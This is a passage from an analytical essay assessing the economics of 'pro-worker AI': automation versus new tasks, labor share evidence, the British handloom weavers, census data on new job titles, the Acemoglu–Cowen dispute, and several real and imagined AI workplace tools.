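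The example shows what screenwriters expected to happen to their pay, which may not be what happens. AI was also only one issue in the strike, along with pay from streaming services. The effect of AI on screenwriters presumably depends on how studios use it. A writer who asks an AI system to check a script for inconsistencies saves some time, but a studio that has the system write the first draft and then pays a writer to polish it buys less of the writer's expertise.

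Word processors weren't good for everyone either. They spared the screenwriter the chore of typing a clean copy of a script, but professional typists made their living from that work. Autor and Thompson argue more generally that the same task may be relatively expert in one occupation and inexpert in another, so automating it can help one group of workers and hurt the other.

The paper's table is therefore too simple in listing automation as lowering the value of expertise. Automation lowers the value of the expertise needed for the automated task, but it can raise the value of workers' remaining expertise, as it did for accounting clerks. The table also lists automation as reducing the labor share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers, and this applies whether the automated tasks are easy or hard. So a technology can reduce the labor share and still raise pay in a particular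 occupation.

### Who gains and who loses from expertise-leveling

Before the pulse oximeter, measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood took several people. A phlebotomist drew the blood, a laboratory technician analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can get a reading in seconds. The medical technician can do more and may earn more, and the hospital saves money. The phlebotomist and the laboratory technician lose some of their work. The doctor could gain or lose. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect experts to do well if they can spend the time they save on work that needs more expertise, such as diagnosing complex cases.

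The 100-task economy illustrates how much income such a tool can move from one group of workers to another. Suppose the economy has 100 workers and produces $10 million. Twenty experts do 20 of the tasks and earn $100,000 each, while 80 less expert workers do 40 tasks and earn $50,000 each. A new tool then lets the less expert workers take over 5 of the experts' tasks. If output stays the same, the experts' pay falls to $75,000 each and the others' rises to $56,250, while workers' total pay remains $6 million.

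The experts would earn $100,000 again only if output grew by a third. But four out of five workers are better off immediately, and the wage gap between the two groups is much smaller. Gans's objection about mass education applies here too.

The example also casts doubt on one entry in the essay's table. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say leveling has an ambiguous effect on the labor share because its effects on different groups of workers offset each other. But when tasks only move from one group of people to another, as they do here, the labor share stays at 60 percent. It falls if the tool also takes over some of the work, because part of the spending then goes to the tool's owners.

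The pulse oximeter seems to be a tool of this kind. Its sensor measures blood oxygen, so nobody has to draw or analyze blood for a routine reading. How the device is classified depends on how broadly one defines a task. If measuring blood oxygen is a single task, the oximeter has moved it from more expert people to a less expert one, which makes it an expertise-leveling technology, and the verdict is "ambiguous". If drawing blood, analyzing it and interpreting the result are three separate tasks, the oximeter has automated at least the first two, and the verdict is "not pro-worker".

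### Do new tasks create only winners?

The essay's claim that new tasks create "only winners" is true in the 100-task economy because the 6 new human tasks replaced 6 that machines did, so nobody lost any work. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume in their main model that new tasks replace the oldest ones, which machines do. If the 6 new tasks had replaced 6 old human tasks, the labor share would have stayed at 60 percent, and the people who did the old tasks could have lost out.

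Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo use a different assumption and add the new tasks to the old ones. With 6 new human tasks there are 106 in total, of which people do 66, so the labor share rises to 62.3 percent. But the economy now spreads its spending over more tasks, and each old task gets only 0.94 percent of it. With equal spending on every task, their equation for small changes in a group's wage becomes

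wage growth = output growth − growth in the number of tasks + growth in the group's own tasks

A group that gets some of the new tasks is likely to gain. For a group that gets none, the last term is zero, so its pay falls unless output grows faster than the number of tasks, which here means by more than 6 percent.

New tasks can also help workers who don't get them. People who get new tasks become more expensive to hire, so firms give some of their old tasks to other workers. The chapter concludes that new tasks "tend to raise the real wages of all skill groups", which leaves open the possibility that some workers lose.

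These calculations also leave out competition between products. A new product can destroy the market for an old expertise without automating anything, because customers prefer it. Digital cameras created work for people who could edit images on a computer and ended most film-developing work. Fiber-optic cable, one of the essay's examples, gave electricians new work in modern buildings, but it also replaced copper telephone lines and reduced demand for technicians who were good at splicing copper.

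Ride-hailing is a harder case because Acemoglu has co-written two different accounts of it. The chapter lists ride-hailing and delivery jobs among its examples of new tasks, while the essay does not count ride-hailing as pro-worker. Both descriptions are reasonable, since driving for an app was a new kind of job and it hurt existing taxi drivers. If it counts as a new task, new tasks can clearly hurt some workers. The authors could exclude it because it needs no new expertise, but the more they define new tasks by their good results, the less the category helps predict those results.

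These objections don't refute a weaker claim, that in both models new human tasks raise the labor share and the average wage, and usually benefit the people who do them. That is enough to support the essay's first premise, which is about the value of labor in general. But new tasks can offset automation for workers as a whole without compensating the workers who lost out. If machines take over 6 human tasks and 6 new human tasks then replace 6 machine tasks, the labor share returns to its original 60 percent, but the people who do the new tasks may not be the ones who did the old ones.

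## Whether new tasks have offset automation in the past

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that workers still receive a substantial share of all income, even though machines have been taking over human tasks since the late 1700s. In the United States and similar countries, this labor share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century and has fallen only over the past four.

Rich countries also automate more than poor ones, yet their workers get a larger share of income. In 2020 workers received 60.5 percent of gross domestic product in Northern America and 58 percent in Europe, compared with about 52 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 51 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. This comparison is fairly weak evidence, weaker than the rise within the United States, because countries differ in much besides automation. Some rely more on oil and mining, for example, which bring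 in a lot of income with few workers.

### Three possible explanations

The first explanation is that automation makes workers so productive that higher wages make up for the tasks they lose. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is unlikely. Automation can raise wages, but in their framework it still lowers the labor share.

The second is that automation creates work elsewhere, such as designing, installing and maintaining the machines. These jobs often need more expertise than the ones the machines replaced. "Building Pro-Worker AI" calls this "surely correct" but hard to measure, and cites studies of the postwar United States that found fairly small effects of this kind across industries.

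Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson favor the third explanation, that new tasks for human experts appeared while machines took over old ones. In nineteenth-century Britain, the new work included technical jobs in new kinds of manufacturing, railway jobs that paid above-average wages, and clerical and accounting jobs.

The second and third explanations overlap. A mechanic who repairs power looms has a new expert task that exists only because weaving was automated. If much new work arises this way, a country that slowed automation would also get less new work.

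The list also leaves out at least two possibilities. As machines get cheaper at tasks they already do, a larger part of spending can go to human work, which raises the labor share without any new tasks. Workers' bargaining power may matter too. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, argue that British workers gained little from early industrialization partly because few could vote and they had no legal right to bargain collectively. New tasks may still be the largest factor, but ruling out two alternatives doesn't show that they are.

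### The British weavers

Automation both created and destroyed work in the British cotton industry. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labor. By about 1795, with power-assisted machines, it took 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, so more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth, which they still did on handlooms at home. Many former spinners became weavers, and the years from about 1780 to 1800 were a golden age for the trade.

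Then factories began to weave by machine. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Acemoglu and colleagues write that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, and they cite Acemoglu and Johnson, who give several figures for different periods:

| Measure of handloom weavers' weekly earnings | Period | Fall |
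|---|---|---|
| In money, from 240 to 99 pence | 1806 to 1820 | 59% |
| In money, from 240 to 75 pence | 1806 to 1830 | 69% |
| Adjusted for prices | 1806 to 1820 | More than half |
| Adjusted for prices | Golden age to about 1820 | About three-quarters |

"Two-thirds" is therefore a fair summary of the fall in money earnings up to 1830. Hourly pay probably fell further, because weavers reportedly worked four days a week in the golden age but were thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. The records are imperfect, since weavers were paid by the piece and some of the evidence comes from their own petitions to Parliament. But several independent sources agree that their pay collapsed.

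It is less clear that the weavers lost valuable expertise. The essay describes them as skilled workers whom the mills replaced with children and unmarried women doing inexpert work. Acemoglu and Johnson also call them skilled in their introduction, but later say weaving "was easily learned" and generally needed little skill or established expertise. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, which would have been difficult in a trade that took years to master. Their high pay seems to have come mostly from a boom in demand for cloth.

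Some of the fall in pay also came too early for power looms to be the main cause. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were already falling in Bolton after 1800, when nearly all weaving was still done by hand. The large number of new weavers probably contributed. The case is good evidence that terrible losses for workers can follow automation, but weaker evidence that the commodification of expertise caused them.

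It also shows how long workers may have to wait for new tasks. Weavers had few other jobs to move to, because spinning was already mechanized and the new weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Average real wages in Britain were roughly flat from the end of the 1700s to 1820 and probably didn't start to rise until the 1830s. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, when a weaver who was 30 in 1815 would have been 65.

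### Counting new work

Data for the twentieth century are much better. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work in the United States with the Census Bureau's internal index of roughly 30,000 job titles. People describe their job on the census form in their own words, and clerks look up the description in the index. When clerks keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

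The economists compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 to find new job titles. They removed titles that only renamed old jobs, so "software applications developer" did not count because "software developer" was already listed. The remaining titles include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010). A few people usually did these jobs before the Bureau listed them, so the dates show when a specialty became common.

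This study is the source of the essay's figure that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs. But the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each job title, so Autor and colleagues estimated these shares. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5 percent of its workers held new titles.

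The same four economists have since checked this method in a follow-up study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026). They used confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023 and matched each worker's own description of their job to the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers held jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method would have given about one in three. The direct count is conservative because they required a closer match for new titles than for old ones. The older method may also be more accurate over a longer period, since people take time to move into new kinds of jobs. Even so, 60 percent is probably too high. Acemoglu gave a lower figure on Conversations with Tyler, saying that new tasks account for about 40 to 50 percent of human work in the United States today.

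Both studies also count only new work. The Bureau rarely removes old titles, so we can't use the index to measure how much work disappeared. Nor can we infer from the large number of people in new jobs what the labor share would have been without those jobs, because some of those people would have done other work that paid nearly as well.

The types of jobs in which new work appears have changed more clearly than the amount of new work. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work, and it included many middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980 it shifted toward high-paid and low-paid jobs. New professional jobs made up for the decline in new middle-paid jobs for workers with a college education, but for other workers the replacement was mostly in low-paid personal and health services. So even if new work offset automation for workers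 as a whole, it mostly didn't offer factory and office workers equally good jobs.

The overall creation of new work may not have slowed. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had jobs introduced in the previous two decades, which is about the same pace per decade as 18.3 percent over five decades. The economists warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because employment in new jobs doesn't build up at a constant rate. But it doesn't support the idea that the labor share fell because less new work was created. Faster automation, or new work of less value to workers, would fit these numbers better.

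### Where new work comes from

Autor and colleagues also tested whether some technologies create new work while others destroy existing work. They compared the text of US patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as "augmentation" if it resembled what the occupation produces, as reflected in its job titles. This use of "augmentation" is broader than the essay's. For example, their method links a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing to the tasks of mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for repairing fingernails to the services of nail technicians.

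New job titles appeared more often in occupations with more augmentation patents, but automation patents did not predict them. A 10 percent increase in exposure to augmentation was associated with about 0.15 percent more employment growth per decade, and the same increase in exposure to automation with about 0.23 percent less. Because these are correlations, the economists repeated the analysis using only patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, since later changes in employment could hardly have caused those breakthroughs. The estimates grew to about 0.4 percent in each direction.

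The study by Autor and colleagues is probably the best evidence for the essay's distinction between technologies that automate and technologies that create new tasks. Occupations with many patents of one kind tended to have many of the other, which suggests that the two often arrive together. The results weakly suggest that automation has hurt employment more since 1980 than before, while augmentation hasn't helped more, but Autor and colleagues say their measures are too rough to be sure.

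Much new work, however, has little to do with technology. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations affected by competition from Chinese imports and faster where a changing population raised demand, especially in care and personal services. The follow-up study used a language model to sort new titles by whether they were plausibly linked to new technology. A little over half of the titles were, but only about a third of the people in new work from 2011 to 2023 held one of them. The rest had jobs such as conference planner or drama therapist.

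The essay's first premise is about technology that creates new tasks. If two-thirds of the people in new work have it because of changes in taste, income or population, the total number of people in new work greatly overstates how many have it because of technology. Technology may still have contributed indirectly, by raising incomes and therefore demand for workers such as sommeliers.

Governments can also create demand for new work without intending to. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in many parts of the country. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that received a factory than in similar counties, though there had been no difference in 1940. Almost all of the gap was in technology-linked jobs. Existing residents seem to have got many of the new jobs. The effect was small, but it is some evidence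 that new work can reach local people when there is demand for it.

### New work and more work

*Building Pro-Worker AI* distinguishes new work, which requires new expertise, from "more work", which means more jobs that use existing expertise. If ten more coffee shops open in a city, they need more baristas, but baristas' expertise doesn't become any scarcer.

The follow-up study looks for this difference in pay. Workers in jobs introduced since 1970 earn about 17 percent more than other workers. Most of that gap exists because new work is more common in well-paid occupations and among educated people. Workers in new jobs earn only about 2 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The advantage is nearly 4 percent for new jobs linked to technology and 1 percent for other new jobs.

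The pay premium for new work also shrinks as the work ages. Jobs added to the index between 2000 and 2018 pay almost 5 percent more than comparable older work, those from 1980 to 2000 about 1.6 percent more, and those from the 1970s slightly less. We would expect this pattern if new expertise pays well because few people have it at first. But the newest jobs might just be better jobs, and people who move into new work might be more able in ways the data don't show. The economists followed individuals from 1940 to 1950 and found that experience of new work predicted higher pay a decade later, even after they accounted for earlier pay. This makes it less likely that differences in ability explain the whole premium, but doesn't rule it out.

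Amazon's warehouse and delivery jobs are hard to classify as either new work or more work, because they were arguably new but quick to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues say they were closer to more work. They add that automation now threatens many of these jobs, perhaps because the work needs so little expertise.

That is consistent with their definition, but the census index isn't based on it. The Census Bureau adds a job title when it is distinct and common, even if the job takes little training. So some of the "new work" in these studies may be "more work" in the essay's sense, especially in low-paid services. More work can still help workers, since a warehouse job may be the best one available to somebody whose factory closed, even if it doesn't make expertise more valuable.

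That person seems less likely to move into new work. Young and highly educated people are the most likely to do it, even within the same occupation. Workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than otherwise similar high school graduates, a sizable gap given the average of 18.3 percent.

### How far the labor share has fallen

The essay's main evidence that automation has outpaced new tasks is the fall in the US labor share between 1981 and 2016, from 58 to 52 percent nationally and from 74 to 46 percent in manufacturing. If manufacturing produced 15 percent of national income throughout, the 28-point fall there would by itself lower the national share by about 4 points.

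The size of the national fall depends on the measure. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing a drop from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. Tyler Cowen told Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler that the share fell only from 62 to 60 percent if equity pay, the company stock some employees receive as compensation, is included. Cowen gave no source or dates, and called such a fall "modestly unfortunate". Acemoglu said it was a great question but never returned to the figure.

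It makes sense to count equity pay because it is part of what workers earn, but it goes mostly to well-paid employees. If it explains most of the missing labor income, then labor as a whole lost little, but workers who receive no stock still fell behind. That would weaken the essay's argument that capital has taken income from labor, but not its argument about inequality.

None of these figures shows what caused the fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) is more useful for that. They compared 722 US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 that differed in how heavily they depended on industries where robots spread quickly, such as car making. Local conditions that affected jobs might also have led American factories to buy robots, so they predicted each area's exposure from how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe. They estimate that one more robot per thousand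 workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

Comparing places can't directly capture benefits that every place shares, such as cheaper cars, so the national estimate depends partly on a model. The study also covers only industrial robots, a small part of automation. But it is good evidence that an automation technology reduced both employment and pay, at least for a couple of decades.

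### Why firms that automate often hire more

Studies of individual firms often seem to contradict this. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that adopted robots increased their total employment. But their competitors shrank, and robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

Suppose an industry has two firms with 100 workers each, all earning $60,000. One firm buys robots, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other:

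| | Workers | Value added | Total pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm before | 100 | $10 million | $6 million | 60% |
| Firm with robots, after | 120 | $15 million | $7.2 million | 48% |
| Competitor, after | 70 | $7 million | $4.2 million | 60% |
| Industry before | 200 | $20 million | $12 million | 60% |
| Industry after | 190 | $22 million | $11.4 million | 52% |

The industry lost 10 jobs, though somebody who studied only the firm with robots would conclude that automation created 20. The industry's labor share fell by 8 points, even though the competitor did not change how it worked.

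A firm that automates can take customers from its competitors, which Aghion, Antonin and colleagues call "business stealing" in *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*. If the competitor is in another country, the domestic industry gains jobs. They contrast a view of automation that stresses the jobs automating firms cut with one that stresses the growth of those firms' market. In a Cato Institute brief on their research on France, they report that automation can go with higher employment even across a whole industry, because firms compete with foreign suppliers of similar goods. They conclude that a country that limits automation to protect jobs may lose them to foreign rivals. However, their measure of automation includes industrial equipment in general, some of which probably helps workers rather than replacing them.

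Results for a whole economy can differ again. People who lose factory jobs may find work in other industries, and customers who pay less for manufactured goods have more to spend elsewhere. The labor share can also change without automation. Suppose a supermarket chain pays workers 50 percent of its value added and small shops pay 70 percent. If the chain grows from half of the market to three-quarters, the labor share in retail falls from 60 to 55 percent, even if neither kind of shop changes how it works. If people spend more on nursing and other services that need many workers, the national labor share can hold steady while factories automate rapidly.

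### Cowen's dispute with Acemoglu

On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen objected mainly to a claim in Acemoglu's new book that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". Cowen thinks automation created that link. He pointed to the growth in living standards since the Industrial Revolution and to high American wages, and asked how often since 1945 automation had reduced real wages overall in a rich country.

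Acemoglu replied that the historical record can't settle this, because automation always came with other changes. He believes wages grew quickly from the 1940s to the 1970s because new tasks gave displaced workers other work to do. Where robots spread fast and new tasks did not, he said, wages fell for workers in jobs such as welding and painting. Cowen answered, "Sure. Some tasks." The robot study supports Acemoglu on those workers and areas, but Cowen had asked about whole countries, and Acemoglu didn't name one.

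The two sides are closer on wages than the exchange suggests. Acemoglu agreed that automation can raise real wages and said he was "100 percent not" against it. *Resolving the automation paradox* goes further and estimates that more automation would raise average US wages while lowering the labor share. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and the paper acknowledges that some workers could lose and inequality could rise.

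The sharper disagreement is about whether automation lowers the labor share at all. In *Does Automation Lower the Labor Share?*, Cowen cited Barany, Patel and Siegel (2026), who used French administrative data from 1994 to 2019. If the task model is right, firms that automate more should lose more routine jobs and see a larger fall in their labor share. Instead, Barany and colleagues found that the share of routine jobs and the labor share within firms were either unrelated or moved in opposite directions. They concluded that automation "is not driving labor share dynamics in France".

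Acemoglu had not heard of the study. He answered that the evidence from firms and industries is "very clear", citing several of his own papers and another 20 or 30, and that only the economy-wide picture is complicated. France is a difficult case for this reply, because the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) reported that he suspected automation was the prime candidate for explaining the fall in the labor share, "certainly in France".

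The two French studies measure different things. *Competing with Robots* looks at firms that bought robots between 2010 and 2015, while Barany and colleagues report a comparison based on changes in routine jobs over 25 years. A firm can also lose routine jobs by outsourcing its cleaning or moving production abroad, which might make the effect of machines harder to measure. But robots are only one kind of automation, and a general theory of automation should also hold for the software that replaced clerks. Autor and his co-authors are more careful than Acemoglu was. They say that studies in many settings link new technology to a falling labor share, but also that recent research has "prominent counterexamples".

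Cowen's last point was that it seems odd to contrast new tasks with automation when they so often come from machines and computers. Acemoglu agreed that they often do, but argued that the balance between new tasks and automation still depends on how firms choose to use the machines. He gave the example of car making, where Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German manufacturers redesigned jobs to create many new tasks when they brought in robots, while American companies did not.

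## The definition tested on real and imagined AI tools

In 2024 the United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics, with median pay of $79,000. They need specific training and a federal certificate to work alone. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for these mechanics that differ in what a worker still has to know.

### Three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics

With the first tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, an uncertified worker wears a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and heat sensors, and follows instructions from the software. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain an aircraft, and they hope to replace the worker with a robot eventually. The tool fails the definition even if the robot never arrives, because airlines have no reason to pay for training once the job doesn't require it.

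If untrained people would do the work for $45,000, mechanics' pay would fall toward that level, even if airlines hired more mechanics. Across 161,000 mechanics, the pay cut would shift about $5.5 billion a year to airlines, and to passengers if fares fell. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that some workers would gain, including people who would otherwise have worse-paid jobs, and pilots and cabin crew, who would spend less time grounded. They still classify the Automator as pure automation because it makes the mechanics' expertise a commodity.

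The second tool, the AMT Assistant, works only with trained technicians (AMTs in the essay). A technician sends it diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay. It asks questions, suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases, like a flight simulator. The technician still has to know the trade, which is why the essay rates the Assistant above the Automator. But the Assistant lets all technicians tackle rare faults they couldn't handle before, and lets juniors do work that airlines used to reserve for veterans.

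Suppose a maintenance station gets 100 difficult repairs a week that only its veterans can do. The Assistant then enables juniors to take over 50 of them. The veterans do well if the station has enough harder work to fill their time, such as faults it used to send to the manufacturer. Otherwise, they face more competition for less work. "Building Pro-Worker AI" therefore places the Assistant "much closer to pro-worker AI", but not among the unambiguously pro-worker tools.

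At the February event, Autor applied the looser test to each tool, according to The Hamilton Project. The Assistant passes for junior workers, because it makes their training more useful, but fails for veterans, because it makes their help less necessary.

The essay also describes field trials that "have demonstrated" better diagnoses, cheaper repairs and faster learning with the Assistant. Both the tool and the trials are imaginary. That is fine in a thought experiment, but the example only illustrates what a pro-worker tool would be like and does not show that anyone can build one.

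The third tool, AMT Liftoff, retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. They practice on virtual spacecraft and then get advice while they work on real ones. The software is much like the Assistant's. Acemoglu and colleagues judge Liftoff the best of the three only because they explicitly assume that almost nobody does the job yet. That assumption is doubtful, since the companies they name, such as SpaceX and Rocket Lab, already launch rockets and presumably employ people to maintain them. If they do, Liftoff would bring those technicians new competitors, and its effect on their pay would depend on how fast spaceflight grows.

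### Tools for engineers and patent examiners

The essay then gives five real examples that are "in the field, either as prototypes or as fully deployed tools". The first is the Electrician's Assistant from Schneider Electric, a multinational that makes and services electrical equipment. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that electricians and engineers send it pictures and other details of faulty hardware, and that it matches these with a large database of earlier problems and suggests what to try next.

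The company's own account is narrower. Nelson, Huguet and Abbas (2024), in *Three ways generative AI is helping our services experts become superheroes*, describe tools for a team of expert engineers who advise customers remotely. One drafts maintenance recommendations from sensor data and the company's knowledge base, another is a chatbot that answers technical questions and cites its sources, and a third summarizes and translates warnings from customers' equipment. Engineers check the results before a customer sees them. The post doesn't mention electricians in the field, though Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also interviewed the company and may know of other uses.

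The main evidence is that engineers halved the time they spend writing reports. This figure comes from engineers who helped introduce the tool, after a few months of use, and the company gives no comparison group. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that there are no data on wages.

Suppose a team of 20 engineers spends 30 percent of its time on reports, and the tool halves that. This saves 15 percent of the team's working time, so 17 engineers could serve the same customers, or all 20 could serve about 18 percent more. Schneider says demand for its services is growing quickly, which makes the second outcome more likely there. In that case, the engineers benefit because demand is growing, and a company in a shrinking market could use the same tool to cut jobs.

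Nelson and colleagues also give a reason to think the tools level expertise. They say Schneider can't expand quickly because its knowledge comes from years of experience, and that AI lets it bring in new people fast enough. That helps the new people but probably makes long experience less scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the tool might increase competition between less and more experienced technicians. They still expect it to be pro-worker because it makes expertise more effective, which is the looser test. The strict test requires it to create new tasks. They say engineers can take on harder assignments, and they "interpret" these as new tasks, but they don't give an example of one.

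The US patent office is a similar case. Before granting a patent, an examiner has to look for "prior art", meaning earlier inventions or publications that show the idea isn't new. Examiners used to search for exact words and dates, and could spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. In 2021 the office began adding AI to its search software. A feature called More Like This finds documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant, even if they use different terms. Examiners can also tell the software which parts of an invention matter most. Searches that took hours on the old system now take seconds.

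By June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features. So the tools are in use, and the essay lacks evidence of that for some of its other examples. But the figure counts an examiner who tried a feature once the same as one who relies on it every day, and it doesn't measure whether the patents got better.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson tentatively judge this tool pro-worker. They think it almost surely qualifies if it allows examiners to make deeper comparisons that were previously infeasible, but it may just save labor if examiners only do the same work faster. The choice seems to lie mostly with the patent office, which can let examiners use the saved hours to search more thoroughly or expect them to process more applications. The hours examiners now get for each application, and how often courts later reject the patents they grant, could show which happened.

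Even a clear improvement might not show up in patent examiners' pay, because they are federal employees paid on a government scale. "Building Pro-Worker AI" defines pro-worker technology by its effect on the value of expertise, and in a case like this no market price measures that value.

### The teaching tool

The teacher's aid would use pupils' answers to short quizzes, perhaps weekly, along with video and other classroom information, to identify what each pupil finds difficult. It would then suggest how to divide the class into small groups and what to teach each one. Teachers could ignore its advice.

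An endnote says that the teacher's aid "does not currently exist" and that a group of experts, including the three economists, is developing it with small technology companies and nonprofits. They planned to evaluate it first in a large Indian state and later in Kenya and Nigeria. Elsewhere, the authors more accurately describe their five examples as "in use or under development". Still, a reader who skips the endnotes would take the teacher's aid for a working product and would not learn that the authors are helping to develop it.

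The project seems to have moved forward since. J-PAL, a research center at MIT that specializes in randomized trials of ways to reduce poverty, lists a pilot in primary schools in India and Kenya, with Acemoglu as one of the researchers. The pilot will examine whether and how teachers use AI-generated guidance, in preparation for a larger randomized trial. According to MIT SHASS's *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*, the Kenyan tool comes from EIDU, a social enterprise, and helps teachers spot gaps in learning and adapt their daily lesson plans. The Indian nonprofit Pratham is developing the other tool, which supports a method of grouping children by what they can already do instead of by age. These may or may not be the tools the endnote refers to, but they serve much the same purpose. The researchers have not announced any results.

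A comparable trial in Colombia is further along. In *Complementing Teachers*, Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2025) set out a plan to randomize low-income secondary schools in Bogotá, giving mathematics teachers in some of them an AI tool for planning lessons. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogotá?* reports that, halfway through the trial, boys outscored girls by 2.09 percentage points in schools without the tool and by 1.26 points in schools with it. The researchers present this as a descriptive pattern and are waiting for the final data. Teachers' reports of how they teach had hardly changed, even though the tool is supposed to work by changing how they teach.

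The evidence on older software is somewhat more encouraging. J-PAL's *AI for social good* summarizes studies of programs that choose each pupil's next exercise based on their last answers. Pupils learned consistently more when schools used these programs alongside classroom teaching, but results were mixed when schools replaced classroom teaching with educational technology. This supports the view that collaboration can work better than automation in schools, at least for pupils.

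The tool's effect on teachers is uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues expect teachers to need new expertise to use it and to teach more flexibly, and think schools might eventually want to hire more of them. Gans replies that the tool might equally let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling. He would welcome that, especially where good teachers are scarce, but argues that nobody can know yet which will happen. The planned trials could partly settle the question if they also tested whether the tool helps inexperienced teachers more than experienced ones. Its effect on pay would be harder to see, because governments set most teachers' pay.

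### Empowerment Companion and Amazon Flex

Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for low-wage workers. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities, and cleaners now use it. It reads the work orders, gives each cleaner a personal list of prompts, and repeats them when needed. A cleaner facing a stubborn grease stain might get a video and advice on which product to use. The tool also uses a camera to check that the work meets the contract, and sends the cleaner back if it doesn't.

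The authors call the tool "potentially pro-worker" because it helps cleaners work better, document their results and perhaps do a wider range of tasks. They report no measurements of its effect on cleaners' work or pay, and there seems to be no published evaluation.

The tool's design is quite close to the Automator's, since both use a camera to follow the work and tell the worker what to do next. The Automator is bad for mechanics because they could lose the value of their expensive training, whereas most people can learn to clean an office fairly quickly. The prompts may enable someone to hold a job if a disability makes it hard for them to remember a sequence of tasks. That is a good reason to welcome the tool, but it has little to do with making expertise scarce or valuable.

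Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare Empowerment Companion with Amazon Flex, the phone app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss the drivers who deliver some of its parcels. They guess that the two tools use similar technology, but they don't regard Flex as pro-worker. The difference, they write, is "intention rather than technology". Empowerment Companion is meant to support workers' autonomy and confidence, while Flex is apparently meant to give central control. They say they can't tell which design works better, or whether employers will find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion like Flex.

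If two similar tools can fall on opposite sides of the line, the five categories classify uses of technology rather than technologies themselves. The authors accept this elsewhere, calling pro-worker AI "a distinct vision for how to use existing and emerging technologies", and Johnson defined it in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* (2026) as "deploying AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise". A classification of uses can still be helpful, but a developer can't guarantee that a product is pro-worker, because the employer that buys it decides how to use it and can change that decision later.

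Intention is also a poor basis for classification, because outsiders can't observe it and good intentions don't determine wages. The makers of the Automator might want to open a well-paid trade to people who can't afford training. It would be easier to check observable features, such as who sees the camera's results, whether the worker can overrule an instruction, and whether the app can dismiss people without a human decision. For example, the camera's finding that a floor needs another mop is feedback if only the cleaner sees it, but surveillance if the manager sees it too.

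Another problem with the comparison is that neither tool makes expertise much more or less valuable, because delivering parcels and cleaning offices require little scarce expertise. The authors object to Flex because it reduces drivers' autonomy. Many people would agree that this is bad for workers, but autonomy isn't part of the paper's definition.

### Workplace surveillance

The same gap appears in their account of AI surveillance, which they present as the opposite of pro-worker technology. They say hundreds of such systems exist. Their main example is Teleperformance, a call-center company that has used AI to watch employees in Colombia who work from home. The system records employees as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers a screenshot if it detects someone eating at their desk or looking at a phone.

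The authors accept that some monitoring is useful, but argue that aggressive monitoring can leave workers afraid to take a break. They cite undercover reporting that Amazon warehouse workers skipped bathroom breaks to keep their jobs, and a survey by the American Psychological Association on monitoring and mental health. A survey can't easily show that monitoring caused the distress, because the most closely watched jobs may be stressful for other reasons. The warehouse report dates from 2018 and the sources on Teleperformance from 2021, so employers didn't need the current generation of AI to monitor workers this way, though it probably makes the monitoring cheaper.

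Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also give an economic reason why surveillance can reduce pay. Suppose a call-center worker could earn $18 an hour elsewhere. The company can't see how hard its staff work, so it pays $21, and they make an effort because they don't want to lose a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call the extra $3 a rent. If cameras let the company check effort directly, it can cut pay to $18 and get the same work. The company gains $3 an hour and the worker loses $3, with no increase in output.

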